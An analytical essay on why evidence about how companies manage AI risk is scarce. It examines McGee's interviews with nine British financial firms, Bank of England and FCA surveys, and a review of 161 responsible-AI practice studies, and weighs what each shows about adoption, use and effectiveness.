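# Why evidence on how companies manage AI risk is scarce, and what research would supply it

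## The claim that theory outweighs evidence, and what would count as evidence

AI risk management means identifying, assessing, reducing and monitoring the risks of the artificial intelligence (AI) an organisation builds or uses, and deciding who is accountable for them. Banks that score loan applicants with AI have reason to do this, as do hospitals, employers and frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the vocabulary comes from older practice in finance and engineering. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a general risk management standard, ISO 31000, and a companion for AI, ISO/IEC 23894. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023.

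There is plenty of advice on how companies should manage AI risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 distinct measures for reducing AI risk from 13 documents. Researchers have complained since at least 2020 that accounts of what organisations do with such advice are much harder to find. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as evidence, which is easiest to see in a single case.

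### A bank and its credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank wants a model to decide on personal loans. The model uses an application form and an account history to estimate the probability that the applicant will default. Somebody has to manage the risks before the launch and for as long as the model runs. McGee (2024), in *Approaching Emergent Risks*, names four activities on which the literature largely agrees: identifying, assessing, responding to and monitoring risks.

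Identification means listing the risks. The bank's records cover people it lent to, so they hold no repayment history for the people it turned away. A postcode may stand in for ethnicity. A recession may disrupt the patterns the predictions depend on, and a loan officer may be unable to tell a customer why they were refused. In terms McGee takes from an earlier review, gaps in the records are a data-level risk, and a model too opaque to explain is a model-level risk.

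Assessment estimates the likelihood and size of each risk. Staff test the model on past loans that were not used to train it, compare its error rates for different groups of applicants, and work out what a bad forecast would cost. If 3 per cent of approved borrowers default in an ordinary year and 7 per cent in a simulated recession, someone has to judge whether the bank can accept the higher rate.

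McGee summarizes the possible responses to a risk as avoiding, mitigating, transferring or accepting it. The bank might avoid the risk by not using the model for mortgages. It might mitigate the risk of unfair refusals by sending every borderline case to a loan officer, and transfer some of the cost of failure through its contract with the model's supplier. It accepts whatever risk remains, preferably in writing. After the launch, staff compare predicted with observed defaults each month and reopen the assessment when the two diverge, so the activities form a loop.

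All of this needs people responsible for it, including someone who signs off the launch and someone with the power to switch the model off. It also matters whether the people who check the model report to a manager whose bonus depends on lending more. McGee, drawing on earlier research, adds that such structures don't guarantee good management, because much also depends on the organisation's culture and on whether people talk to each other.

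### Adoption, use and effectiveness

A paper that proposes human review of borderline refusals, or compares five schemes for it, is conceptual work. It offers frameworks, principles or taxonomies without collecting data on what organisations do. An empirical study collects such data through interviews, surveys, observation, documents or experiments. Conceptual work is not inferior, since researchers would hardly know what to ask a bank without it, but it cannot show whether any bank actually reviews its refusals.

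Some empirical studies establish much more than others. Evidence of adoption shows that an organisation has a policy, role or procedure. At the bank, it would be a written rule that an officer must review each borderline refusal, or the name of the executive responsible for the model. This is the easiest kind of evidence to get, since an annual report or one phone call may supply it.

A company's public statement that it recognises a risk falls short even of that if it describes no response. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, warns against reading such an acknowledgement as a sign of effective mitigation. Familiarity with a framework is weaker still. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) points out that many people know the NIST framework but far fewer have used it.

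Evidence of use shows that people follow the procedure and that it changes decisions. The bank's case files could show how many of the last 1,000 borderline refusals an officer opened, how long the officer spent on each, and how many the officer reversed. If officers opened all 1,000, spent twenty seconds on each and reversed none, the bank followed its rule but the reviews changed nothing for applicants. Minutes of a meeting at which the model's checkers delayed its launch would also be evidence of use. Researchers without access to such records have to rely on self-report, which is what people say about their own practice, and people asked about a procedure may well describe the rule even when they do something different.

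Evidence of effectiveness shows that the procedure reduces harm or the chance of it, and collecting it requires a comparison. The bank could introduce the review in half its branches, chosen at random, and count wrongful refusals in both halves. If branches with the review turn away 40 creditworthy people per 1,000 applicants and the others turn away 55, the review prevents 15 wrongful refusals per 1,000 applicants. But a refusal is wrongful if the person would have repaid, and nobody can observe the repayment of a loan that the bank never made. To learn the true numbers, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people it meant to refuse, then wait a year or two to see who repays.

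Precautions against rare disasters are especially hard to evaluate. If a failure has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, the probability of ten years without one is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent. If good risk management halves the annual chance to 1 per cent, that probability rises to about 90 per cent. An observer who sees ten years without a failure has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the risk management works. Anyone assessing a frontier developer's precautions against catastrophe has the same problem.

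Not every organisation moves through the grades in order. A veteran loan officer who distrusts the model and quietly rechecks its refusals may protect more customers than a policy would, and a researcher who collects only policies will miss her work. The more common worry is that an organisation has policies that do little to reduce risk. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* describes a stress test set in consumer lending, with four organisational roles, two AI deployments and three hard cases. The test scores each response separately for governance value and for plausible risk reduction, and risk reduction proved harder to achieve. The risk reduction score is a judgement that a measure would probably reduce risk, which is weaker evidence than a count of people spared harm.

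### Where the claim comes from

McGee, who interviewed nine practitioners in British finance, states the claim most bluntly, writing that "Conceptual AI RM work predominates" (RM means risk management) and that empirical studies focused on industry are limited. McGee cites no source for that sentence, but cites Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl's *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2022) for neighbouring statements that empirical work is limited and that academics are asking for more.

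The article by Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl is itself conceptual. They analysed the literature, sorted AI risks and guidelines into six categories, from technological to legal, and built these into a four-layer framework for the public sector. Their report that empirical research is scarce deserves attention because they read widely, but they classified risks and did not sort studies by method, and they focused on the public sector rather than industry. McGee also names exceptions, among them a 2023 study by Solomon and Davis of AI risk governance across Australian industries, which found organisations generally unprepared.

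Schneider, Abraham and colleagues (2020) made an earlier version of the complaint in *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses*, observing that philosophers and regulators discussed AI governance thoroughly while "few works target companies". They responded by deriving a conceptual framework from the literature. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) makes much the same observation, that methods often remain theoretical or confined to one domain and lack validation across different organisations, and responds with a review of existing approaches. Researchers can produce frameworks and reviews from published literature but need a company to grant them access for an empirical study, which may be why this pattern continues.

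The most authoritative statement comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report concludes that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world "remains limited". It attributes this to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring, which makes it hard to tell how much current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies carry them out.

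Bengio and colleagues are similarly unsure about voluntary commitments. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, documents in which a frontier developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. That is evidence of adoption, but Bengio and colleagues list as open questions how far companies meet their various voluntary commitments, what gets in their way, and how the frameworks fit into the rest of their risk management. A study they cite found that companies had kept some earlier commitments much better than others.

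The judgement that evidence is missing probably didn't overlook much published evidence, because industry reviewers would have called attention to it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all listed as reviewers, and they had both the chance and the motive to point out proof that their own practices work. They may have internal evidence that they prefer to keep private, in which case the evidence exists but is unpublished.

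The claim that theory outweighs evidence covers at least three complaints. Schneider and colleagues say that too few papers are about companies, McGee says that too few of the papers on AI risk management rest on data, and Bengio and colleagues say that too little is known about whether the practices reduce harm. A hundred more interview studies would answer McGee's complaint but do little to address that of Bengio and colleagues, because interviews can show that a bank reviews its refusals but can hardly show how many people the review spares from harm.

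### What the counts rest on

Literature reviews should settle McGee's version of the claim, because reviewers can count papers by method. The most direct count comes from AI governance, a broader field that covers rules, oversight and ethics as well as risk. A systematic review of how organisations govern AI began with 1,071 articles from 2010 to 2021 and kept 68. The reviewers classed 61 of these (90 per cent) as conceptual, four as literature reviews and three (4 per cent) as empirical. They listed the poor understanding of implementation among the field's main gaps.

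The reviewers' choices had some influence on the result. On the advice of two experts, they added "ethics" to the search terms, which brings in work by philosophers, who seldom collect data. The reviewers suggest that the link with ethics explains part of the imbalance. They left out medical databases, and they finished searching in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before most frontier developers had any safety framework to study. Different choices would probably not have raised the number of empirical papers from three to sixty, but the 90 per cent figure covers only the literature they searched, up to that date.

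Somer and Thalmann's *Risk Management of AI in Industry* (2023) is closer to the right subject. They searched the literature for ways to manage the risks of industrial AI and found 226 records. They removed 101 duplicates, then 47 papers on medicine and pharmaceuticals, then 43 that were off topic, including some on using AI to manage other risks. They found four main approaches in the remaining 35: regulation of algorithms, governance, certification and auditing.

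That result partly reflects what the literature contains, but it also reflects how Somer and Thalmann searched. Their keywords included "regulation", "governance", "auditing" and "certification", so they were likely to find mostly papers on those subjects. A paper on how factory engineers cope with a faulty quality-control model would have been less likely to be included if it used none of those words. They also sort the papers by approach and by phase of implementation, so their categories don't show how many of the 35 collected data.

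The balance between theory and evidence can also depend heavily on how studies are classified. *Ethical and Inclusive Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Knowledge Societies*, a preprint, reviews 127 studies, and its appendix classes 30 per cent as conceptual, 13 per cent as qualitative empirical work and 9 per cent as quantitative. The appendix has separate rows for mixed-methods studies and for experiments and protocols, and including these brings the empirical total to 36 studies, against 38 conceptual ones. Other rows, such as "conference paper" and "book chapter", record where a study appeared rather than its method. The preprint is about ethical and inclusive AI in education, so its percentages are not evidence about risk management in companies.

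In *Toward Effective AI Governance*, Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025) reviewed nine existing reviews, chosen from 55. They included only reviews that offered practical recommendations, mechanisms or frameworks for organisations, but found that only some described concrete company-level mechanisms, such as audit procedures or ethics committees. They call for empirical validation. They excluded primary studies, so their review could cover fieldwork only if one of the nine had already included it.

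This evidence supports McGee on the direction of the imbalance, but its size is unknown. Testing the claim would require a count, by method, of studies of AI risk management in companies, and none of these reviews provides one. Even a ratio would not show that evidence is scarce. If 90 per cent of a literature of ten thousand papers is conceptual, the remaining thousand could still be a very good evidence base. Relevant studies may also use different terms. One review covers 161 studies of people who build AI, a body of work that mostly uses the term "responsible AI", so someone who searches for "risk management" could easily miss it.

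### A term without settled edges

Researchers also disagree about what counts as risk management. All 13 documents that Saeri and colleagues scanned refer to it, and they put 125 of the 831 measures, or 15 per cent, in that category. The documents that define the term usually include identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. Some add governance, meaning the rules, procedures and culture around those tasks, and others stress monitoring a system once it is in use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their own category overlaps with others, since monitoring after deployment has a separate category. They see the confusion as a sign that the concept is still new. Their 13 documents deal mainly with the most capable general-purpose models, so usage inside a bank may be more settled, or unsettled in different ways.

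Careful authors define risk management differently, even within the same year. Bengio and colleagues treat governance as its central part, the one that makes the others work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) follows the ISO stages from planning through to mitigation and leaves out monitoring, communication and reporting to keep its scope manageable. That is sensible for a paper, but a researcher who used the same scope to define risk management would visit the bank and never ask about the monthly comparison of defaults or who can switch the model off.

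Experts are unsure as well, though the figure usually cited for this needs careful reading. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 51 replied. When asked whether such companies should practise enterprise risk management, 25.5 per cent of respondents chose "I don't know", the highest share for any of the 50 practices listed. Saeri and colleagues round this to 26 per cent and relay the explanation that many respondents did not know what the practice was.

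That explanation is plausible. Enterprise risk management is a corporate term for handling all of an organisation's risks together, and AI safety specialists could easily never have come across it. But some of the 13 people who ticked the box may have understood the term and doubted that it suited an AI company. People who don't know the term may also still know the work it describes, since 98 per cent of respondents agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model, which is a large part of risk management. The survey asked what companies should do, so even near-unanimous agreement is no evidence that any of them does it.

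The confusion over terms can make surveys of companies misleading. A bank may have a team that has checked statistical models for twenty years, starting long before anyone called them AI, yet its staff might truthfully say they have no AI risk management. A software firm with a page of AI principles on its website might truthfully say it does. A researcher who asked only whether each company had AI risk management would record the software firm as better managed.

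## Nine interviews in British finance

Between June and August 2023, McGee interviewed nine people in British finance, each at a different firm, about how their employers handled the risks of AI. The study is small, and McGee admits to being inexperienced as a researcher and short of time. But it shows roughly what one person without special access can find out about how companies manage AI risk. The reasons it stayed small probably also explain why many similar studies were never done.

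### Why finance, and what model risk management is

Financial firms took up AI early, and their mistakes can do serious damage to customers. Citing a 2022 survey by two regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), McGee reports that 72 per cent of firms were designing or implementing AI. The next edition of the survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), splits the 2022 result into 58 per cent already using AI and 14 per cent planning to, so fewer firms had a running system to manage than McGee's figure suggests.

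Finance can also build on an older practice, model risk management, which means screening and controlling the risks of relying on models. A model here is any calculation whose output somebody acts on. In rough outline, the bank with the credit-scoring model would enter it in a register and state its purpose. People who did not build the model would test it and record where it fails, and a committee would approve it for certain uses only. Once the model was running, someone would monitor its output, have the power to override it, and have it retested when the data changed.

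None of this depends on whether the model counts as AI. According to regalert.today's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026), the Bank of England and its supervisory arm still base their approach to AI on model risk principles that apply to any technology.

That makes finance a favourable case. If financial firms cope well with AI, that is little evidence of how hospitals or recruiters cope, since they may have no register of models and nobody to test them. McGee suggests that the findings are relevant to other industries because AI applications resemble one another, but even if they do, the procedures for managing them differ between industries.

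### Who agreed to talk

McGee looked for people who knew both the AI and the risk procedures at their firm. McGee contacted some through publicly listed email addresses and others through professional contacts, and earlier participants referred three more. The interviews lasted between 36 and 75 minutes. McGee started each one with the same questions, to allow comparison between firms, and then followed up on whatever seemed promising. McGee transcribed the recordings by hand and sent the transcripts to participants for correction. For the thematic analysis, McGee labelled passages by what they described, then grouped the labels into themes, without starting from a fixed checklist.

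McGee chose interviews after ruling out three other designs. Participants demanded strict anonymity, which focus groups with people from rival firms could not provide. Case studies would have required much more material from each company than McGee could get, and a survey would have needed more respondents than McGee could reach. Corporate hesitation and the deadline limited the study to nine interviews. McGee doubts that it reached saturation, the point where new interviews add nothing, although the last few produced fewer new ideas.

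Most of these obstacles had little to do with McGee, though a better-connected researcher might have got further. A firm that describes its weak controls to a stranger has to worry that competitors, customers or a regulator will find out, and it gets little in return.

The nine firms were four asset managers, a wealth manager, an investment bank, a financial planner, a financial advisory firm and a hedge fund. None was a retail bank or an insurer, so the study doesn't cover lending, and McGee found no firm that used AI for anything high-risk. One asset manager, firm A, used no AI because it trusted its existing models and could see how they worked. This counts as avoiding the risk, but McGee reports several findings about AI oversight as true of "all" firms, when at most eight could have been describing their own practice.

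### Four firms kept their procedures and four changed them

McGee's main finding is a split among the eight firms that used AI. Four, which McGee calls Maintainers, introduced no new risk procedures for it. Three of these were using AI to sharpen the predictions of investment models they already had, and they applied their usual testing and human checks to it. A developer at one of them said, "Black box models have been going for 30 years." The fourth used a Microsoft tool to automate back-office work. It had already revised its procedures for an earlier kind of automation, and found that they still suited the new tool.

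The other four, the Adaptors, used AI to do things they had not done before, such as summarising client calls, auditing financial advice or giving automated advice. (One passage labels these firms G to J, but there is no firm J, and the rest of the study indicates they are F to I.) All four built human oversight into the new applications, improved staff training and made contingency plans for a system failure. At two firms, these plans included going back to the old manual process. Two firms also audited more often and with more attention to AI, and two formed teams that mixed developers with risk experts. Two adopted rules and software to make models easier to explain, and one tightened its handling of sensitive data.

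McGee attributes the split to what the firms used AI for, which is reasonable because a new use can bring risks that existing procedures don't cover. Firm size or the interviewees' jobs could also explain it. In the table of participants, three of the four Maintainers are in the smaller size band, with at least 100 employees, while all four Adaptors had at least 1,000. McGee interviewed two developers, an investment manager and a director of digital enablement at the Maintainers, and a product manager, a director, a senior manager and a chief executive at the Adaptors. A developer may not have heard that a committee had rewritten the firm's procedures. Eight firms are too few to separate these explanations.

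### A person checks the output, and nobody measures the risk

Every participant relied on human oversight. At some firms a person approved each output before anyone acted on it (a "human in the loop"), and at others staff audited outputs afterwards. Participants valued human oversight because it seemed to cover many problems, including bad data, biased outputs and models too opaque to inspect. It also satisfied regulators, who want a named person to be accountable.

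They were less sure that it worked. The investment manager at firm D was not worried about AI-generated trades because "ultimately the override catches it as it happens". But McGee lists the same person among four who acknowledged that a convincing but wrong output can fool the human who checks it. Three participants wanted more training for overseers, but the study has no figures on how often people overrode a model or how often they were right to do so. The interviews supply evidence of adoption and some self-report about use, but no evidence of effectiveness.

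The Adaptors had changed how they responded to and monitored risks, but largely not how they identified and assessed them. Participants said that methods for assessing AI risk were undeveloped and lacked quantified measures. The firms did test their models, and two participants described having several people cross-check a model in different software. Such tests measure how often a forecast is wrong, but not how likely an AI summary of a client's call is to lead to bad advice, or what that advice would cost. Without those numbers, a firm that says the remaining risk is acceptable is relying on judgement. Several participants put more faith in reacting quickly. The hedge fund's chief executive complained that firms don't decide in advance who will deal with an incident and how they will learn from it.

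### Can one employee speak for a firm?

The interviews make it hard to accept McGee's argument that one well-chosen employee's account can stand for the firm's overall approach "with reasonable certainty". None of the nine interviewees worked in a risk team, and McGee concedes that they may have had imperfect knowledge of the subject. All nine described risk management as shared between the people closest to the models and a separate oversight team, so McGee heard about that team only from people outside it. The product manager at the investment bank said the work was compartmentalised, with no centralised way of dealing with it yet.

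If each informant at the eight AI-using firms had an 80 per cent chance of being right about whether the firm had changed its procedures, the chance that all eight were right would be about 17 per cent (0.8 to the eighth power). On average, 1.6 firms would be misclassified, so the real split might be five to three or six to two.

The 80 per cent figure is invented, and a study with one informant per firm cannot supply a real one. A second informant at each firm would help. If two colleagues are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 32 per cent of yes-or-no questions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A researcher who observed that rate could work back to the accuracy. In practice the errors would overlap, because two people who have read the same policy can both wrongly believe that staff follow it, which is a reason to ask for records as well.

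Some of what McGee heard is more reliable than this suggests. A developer knows, for example, whether anyone can override the developer's own model. Claims that something is absent are less reliable, because a person outside the risk team can't easily know that a procedure doesn't exist. Unfortunately, two of the more interesting findings are claims of absence: that the Maintainers added no new procedures and that firms had no quantified measures of AI risk. Sending transcripts back to participants would catch misheard words but not participants' mistaken beliefs.

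### Two earlier studies with different informants

McGee names two broader empirical studies, and both drew on people who saw their organisations from a different position than McGee's participants did. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners from six technology-using companies between June and August 2022, mostly for about an hour each. The interviewees specialised in the social and ethical risks of AI, so they were much closer to the work than McGee's participants. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. Four of the seven authors had Google affiliations, and the team first invited people it knew of through networking, publications and conference talks. These connections are probably a large part of why the team got 30 interviews and McGee got nine.

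The study had an average of five participants per company, so the researchers could in principle have compared colleagues' accounts. Readers can't make that comparison because the table of participants gives roles but not employers.

Half of each interview dealt with current practice, and Rismani and colleagues describe existing processes for assessing and reducing risk as disjointed and inconsistent. The other half covered participants' reactions to two methods from safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis, staff list the ways each function of a system could fail, score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the three scores and deal with the highest results first. In system theoretic process analysis, they map who controls what and look for control actions that are missing, wrong or badly timed, such as a loan officer's review after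 the refusal letter has gone out.

The scoring method might supply the numbers that McGee's firms lacked, although multiplying three guesses produces a ranking rather than a probability. Participants thought both methods could add useful structure but doubted that they would fit the pace of the industry. These were first impressions of a proposal, so they show what practitioners think of the methods, not what happens when a company uses them.

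Solomon and Davis, of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), based their report on AI governance in Australia on surveys, structured interviews and workshops with more than 300 company directors and executives, along with UTS's legal analysis and desk research. UTS's press release, *Corporate leaders take note* (2023), says that around two-thirds of Australian organisations were using AI or actively planning to, and that organisations were routinely deploying it without clear strategies or adequate safeguards.

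McGee's participants were much more comfortable and thought their firms' existing procedures were mostly adequate. Finance may really be better prepared because of model risk management. But a director thinking about strategy and legal duties and a developer thinking about one well-tested model could also give opposite answers about the same firm.

### What regulators have found since

Later evidence supports what McGee's participants said about caution, but gives less support to their confidence. The largest source is the survey series the Bank of England runs with the FCA. In the 2024 edition, as summarised in Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84 per cent of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework, and over half reported nine or more AI-specific governance frameworks, controls or processes. Most also named three or more accountable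 people or bodies, which makes the 84 per cent figure a little less reassuring.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) followed in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of which completed the full survey, and that 86 per cent of respondents were using AI. Among the 105, 94 per cent had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported each of ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews and tests for leakage. So at least 44 per cent, or about 46 firms, had a policy but did not report ongoing monitoring.

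This seems to contradict McGee, whose participants said human oversight gave them continuous monitoring, but the two sources may mean different things by "monitoring". A manager who glances at every trade might call that monitoring, while a survey respondent may use the word only for tracking a model's error rate over time.

A firm probably passes a regulator's questionnaire through several departments before submitting it, so the answers depend less on one employee. The firm is still reporting on itself to an organisation that can punish it. Whittaker, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, notes that the 2026 survey was voluntary, and firms with good AI governance were perhaps more likely to complete it. The regulators warn against comparing years directly, because the respondents and the scope have changed.

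McGee's firms were all reluctant to let AI act on its own, and the Maintainers said that more autonomy, or direct contact with clients, would strain their procedures. In 2026 only 2 per cent of full respondents had deployed agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) with broad autonomy. But 80 per cent had agents of some kind, 46 per cent had systems that could execute actions within predefined rules, and 16 per cent used agents for automated customer communications. The confidence the Maintainers expressed in 2023 therefore applied to more limited uses of AI than many firms had by 2026.

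The safeguard they all relied on, keeping a human in the loop, has also lost some official support. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

Some evidence suggests that firms' procedures do change decisions. regalert.today's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), on meetings that the Bank of England convened in late 2025, says that cautious risk departments and traditional model validation were slowing the deployment of AI. However, the complaint came with calls for updated supervisory expectations, so firms had a reason to stress the delays. It also fits poorly with the Maintainers' account of AI passing smoothly through existing controls, and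 McGee interviewed nobody from a risk department who could be asked about the discrepancy.

Supervisors can see more than any of these researchers because they can require firms to hand over records. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws examples of good practice and areas for improvement from supervisory work, industry engagement and schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, relays a media alert that summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind deployment. These findings are much worse than what McGee heard, and the regulator did not depend on a single employee's account.

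It still doesn't show how common the problems are, because a regulator picks such examples to instruct firms rather than to represent them. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* cites lawyers who say the FCA found failings at more than 200 companies. To turn that count into a rate, a reader would need to know how many companies the FCA examined and what it counted as a failing.

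## A review of 161 studies of people who build AI

McGee's interviews and the regulators' surveys cover one industry in one country. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader review of 161 peer-reviewed studies in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with people who build AI in companies. It is the strongest evidence against the claim that such research is scarce. Interviews appear in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, so researchers have interviewed about 2,900 people, compared with McGee's nine.

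The "responsible AI" label covers research on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Whether that research also counts as evidence on risk management depends on what the researchers asked and whom they asked.

### How Deng and colleagues searched

Deng and colleagues, all nine of whom had published qualifying studies, began with 45 papers they already knew. They then ran keyword searches in four computer science databases and in several that cover other disciplines, such as PubMed and Web of Science. The databases for other disciplines returned too many results to read, so they stopped at the first 300 for each query. Finally, they followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They ended the search in August 2025.

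To qualify, a study had to collect data from human participants, include people who work in industry, and deal with AI rather than software in general. The first rule excludes case studies without human participants, and Deng and colleagues give as one example a 2023 paper on putting AI fairness into operation at LinkedIn. A study that interviewed ten of the bank's loan officers about how they review borderline refusals would qualify, but a study of the bank's case files would not, even though the files are better evidence of use. The corpus therefore relies on what people say partly because Deng and colleagues chose to collect that kind of study.

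The review probably missed some relevant work too. Its published search string includes "fairness", "ethics", "harm" and "safety" but not "risk". Its reference list includes the interviews by Rismani and colleagues on safety engineering but not McGee's study. The peer-review requirement also rules out regulators' surveys and reports such as the Australian one by Solomon and Davis.

Of the 161 studies, two date from 2019, 11 from 2020, 21 from 2022, 37 from 2023, 49 from 2024 and 21 from the first eight months of 2025. The review gives no figure for 2021, but that leaves 20 for the year and makes about 33 by the end of it. The systematic review of AI governance that classed 90 per cent of its papers as conceptual found only three empirical ones up to the same date because it used different search terms and inclusion rules.

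Deng and colleagues left out conceptual papers, so their count can't show whether those still outnumber the empirical ones. They probably do, but McGee's complaint matters much less if the empirical minority includes 161 studies.

The studies used a narrow range of methods. Of the 161, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. A few researchers did fieldwork inside a company.

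### More specialists and tools, but not much more support

Studies published between 2019 and 2022 often describe developers who had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work until they took part in the research. Privacy was the main exception, because of laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Testing for bias usually depended on individuals who cared about it, and in one study it began with what participants called "water cooler conversations".

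Studies published since 2023 describe more organised work than earlier studies did. Participants know more about the issues, and companies have created jobs such as AI ethics specialist and responsible AI policy analyst. Many teams have a regular procedure for testing models for bias. Participants in early studies had often never heard of the software toolkits researchers showed them, but later participants use such toolkits, including Microsoft's Fairlearn, and adapt them to their own products. Some teams keep internal databases of failures reported by users. For some employees, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets, which is better evidence that the practice is in use than a policy would be.

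The same studies report problems that have hardly changed. According to Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 papers found that even people assigned to this work often lack the expertise or training they need. More than 120 also mention that companies give the work lower priority than developing AI, and over 100 describe the available guidelines and tools as too abstract to apply. Small companies have the most trouble because they can seldom spare anyone for the work.

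A company can adopt a procedure and get little from it. Balayn and colleagues (2023) reported that many practitioners ran all the fairness metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. A bank that did this would have a completed bias test on file without knowing whether its model was biased. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

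The number of papers that report a problem does not measure the share of companies that have it. Deng and colleagues did not grade the studies by quality, so a survey of more than 1,000 executives and a set of ten interviews each count as one paper. Researchers also tend to ask about problems that earlier researchers found, which raises the counts.

### Did companies change, or did researchers interview different people?

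The evidence of improvement since 2023 comes largely from comparing studies with different participants. As companies created specialist jobs, researchers could recruit specialists, who know more about bias testing than the average developer. The finding that companies now have established procedures is based partly on a study of AI fairness specialists (Smith and colleagues, 2025). Surveys have the same weakness. Oldfield (2024) found that a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than in a 2019 study, but acknowledged that the two samples differed.

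Interviewing the same people again avoids much of this problem. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 2023. Deng and colleagues describe the second round as a return to the same 26 practitioners, while Vaast's abstract gives 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023. The two accounts would agree if 26 people took part in both rounds.

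These practitioners, regardless of how much experience they had with responsible AI work, felt that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important. A change in recruitment can't explain that, but dropout might explain a little of it, if developers who found the subject tedious were less willing to talk about it again. ChatGPT also came out between the two rounds, and the public attention that followed could have changed how developers talked about ethics without changing how their employers worked.

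Vaast mainly studied moral ambivalence, the difficulty of deciding what to do when both sides have reasonable arguments. The repeat interviews are good evidence that developers' perceptions changed, but much weaker evidence that any company now catches a faulty model it would have launched in 2020.

### What people tell a researcher

Most of the studies rely on what people report about themselves. People tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. A developer interviewed by an AI ethics researcher can easily guess which answers will make a good impression.

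This is a particular problem for claims about trends, because over-reporting may grow as a norm spreads. Suppose the same 40 per cent of developers test their models for bias in both 2020 and 2024. If a tenth of the others falsely claim to do so in 2020, the survey figure will be 46 per cent. If developers have since learned that bias testing is expected, and three tenths of the others make the claim in 2024, the figure will rise to 58 per cent even though nobody has changed what they do.

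Fear can also distort the answers. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that employees take on great personal risk when they raise ethics issues, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. Such employees may refuse an interview or tone down their criticism, even if the researcher promises anonymity.

On the other hand, people who do responsible AI work have a reason to stress how little support they get, since a published complaint may help them get more. Their complaints are therefore less like admissions against their own interest than they first appear. Still, lobbying is unlikely to explain all of them, given how many studies report them over six years. If people exaggerate, the studies are less reliable on how severe the lack of support is than on whether it exists.

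The cases where researchers watched people work are more convincing. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists who trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Few would have volunteered this in an interview, because they didn't know they were doing it.

Most of the studies are about individuals rather than companies, which is another limitation. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on 26 interviews with people from 19 organisations. If each interview was with a different person, at least 12 of those organisations had a single informant, the same weakness that made McGee's findings about firms uncertain. The interviews can still show what obstacles practitioners face, which was closer to the study's purpose.

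Recruitment helps to explain why researchers settle for this. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) ran an online survey and interviewed some of its respondents. They couldn't filter for people who work on AI, so they filtered for related skills such as coding and interface design, then screened out those without AI experience. They completed ten interviews, and attributed the small number to the difficulty of getting experts to give up that much time. People recruited individually can describe their own work, but researchers can't easily check those accounts with their colleagues.

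### Conflicting figures and authors from Microsoft

The studies come mostly from Western countries, and only nine of the 161 papers include participants from Asia. The little evidence available suggests that practitioners' views differ by country. Di (2023), one of the few papers to compare countries, found that Chinese practitioners were more optimistic about big data than American ones, who worried about racial and gender inequality.

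The American share of the corpus is less clear, because Deng and colleagues give two figures for it. In their overview, 130 of the 161 papers, or around 80 per cent, include participants from the United States. Later they report that 38.42 per cent of studies recruited in the United States and 14.21 per cent in the United Kingdom. These lower figures probably describe authors rather than participants. Deng and colleagues count 73 papers with authors based in the United States and about 27 with authors based in the United Kingdom, and dividing those counts by 190 gives 38.42 and 14.21 per cent. The 190 could be the total number of country affiliations, since a paper can have authors from several countries. If so, the 80 per cent figure is the one to use for participants.

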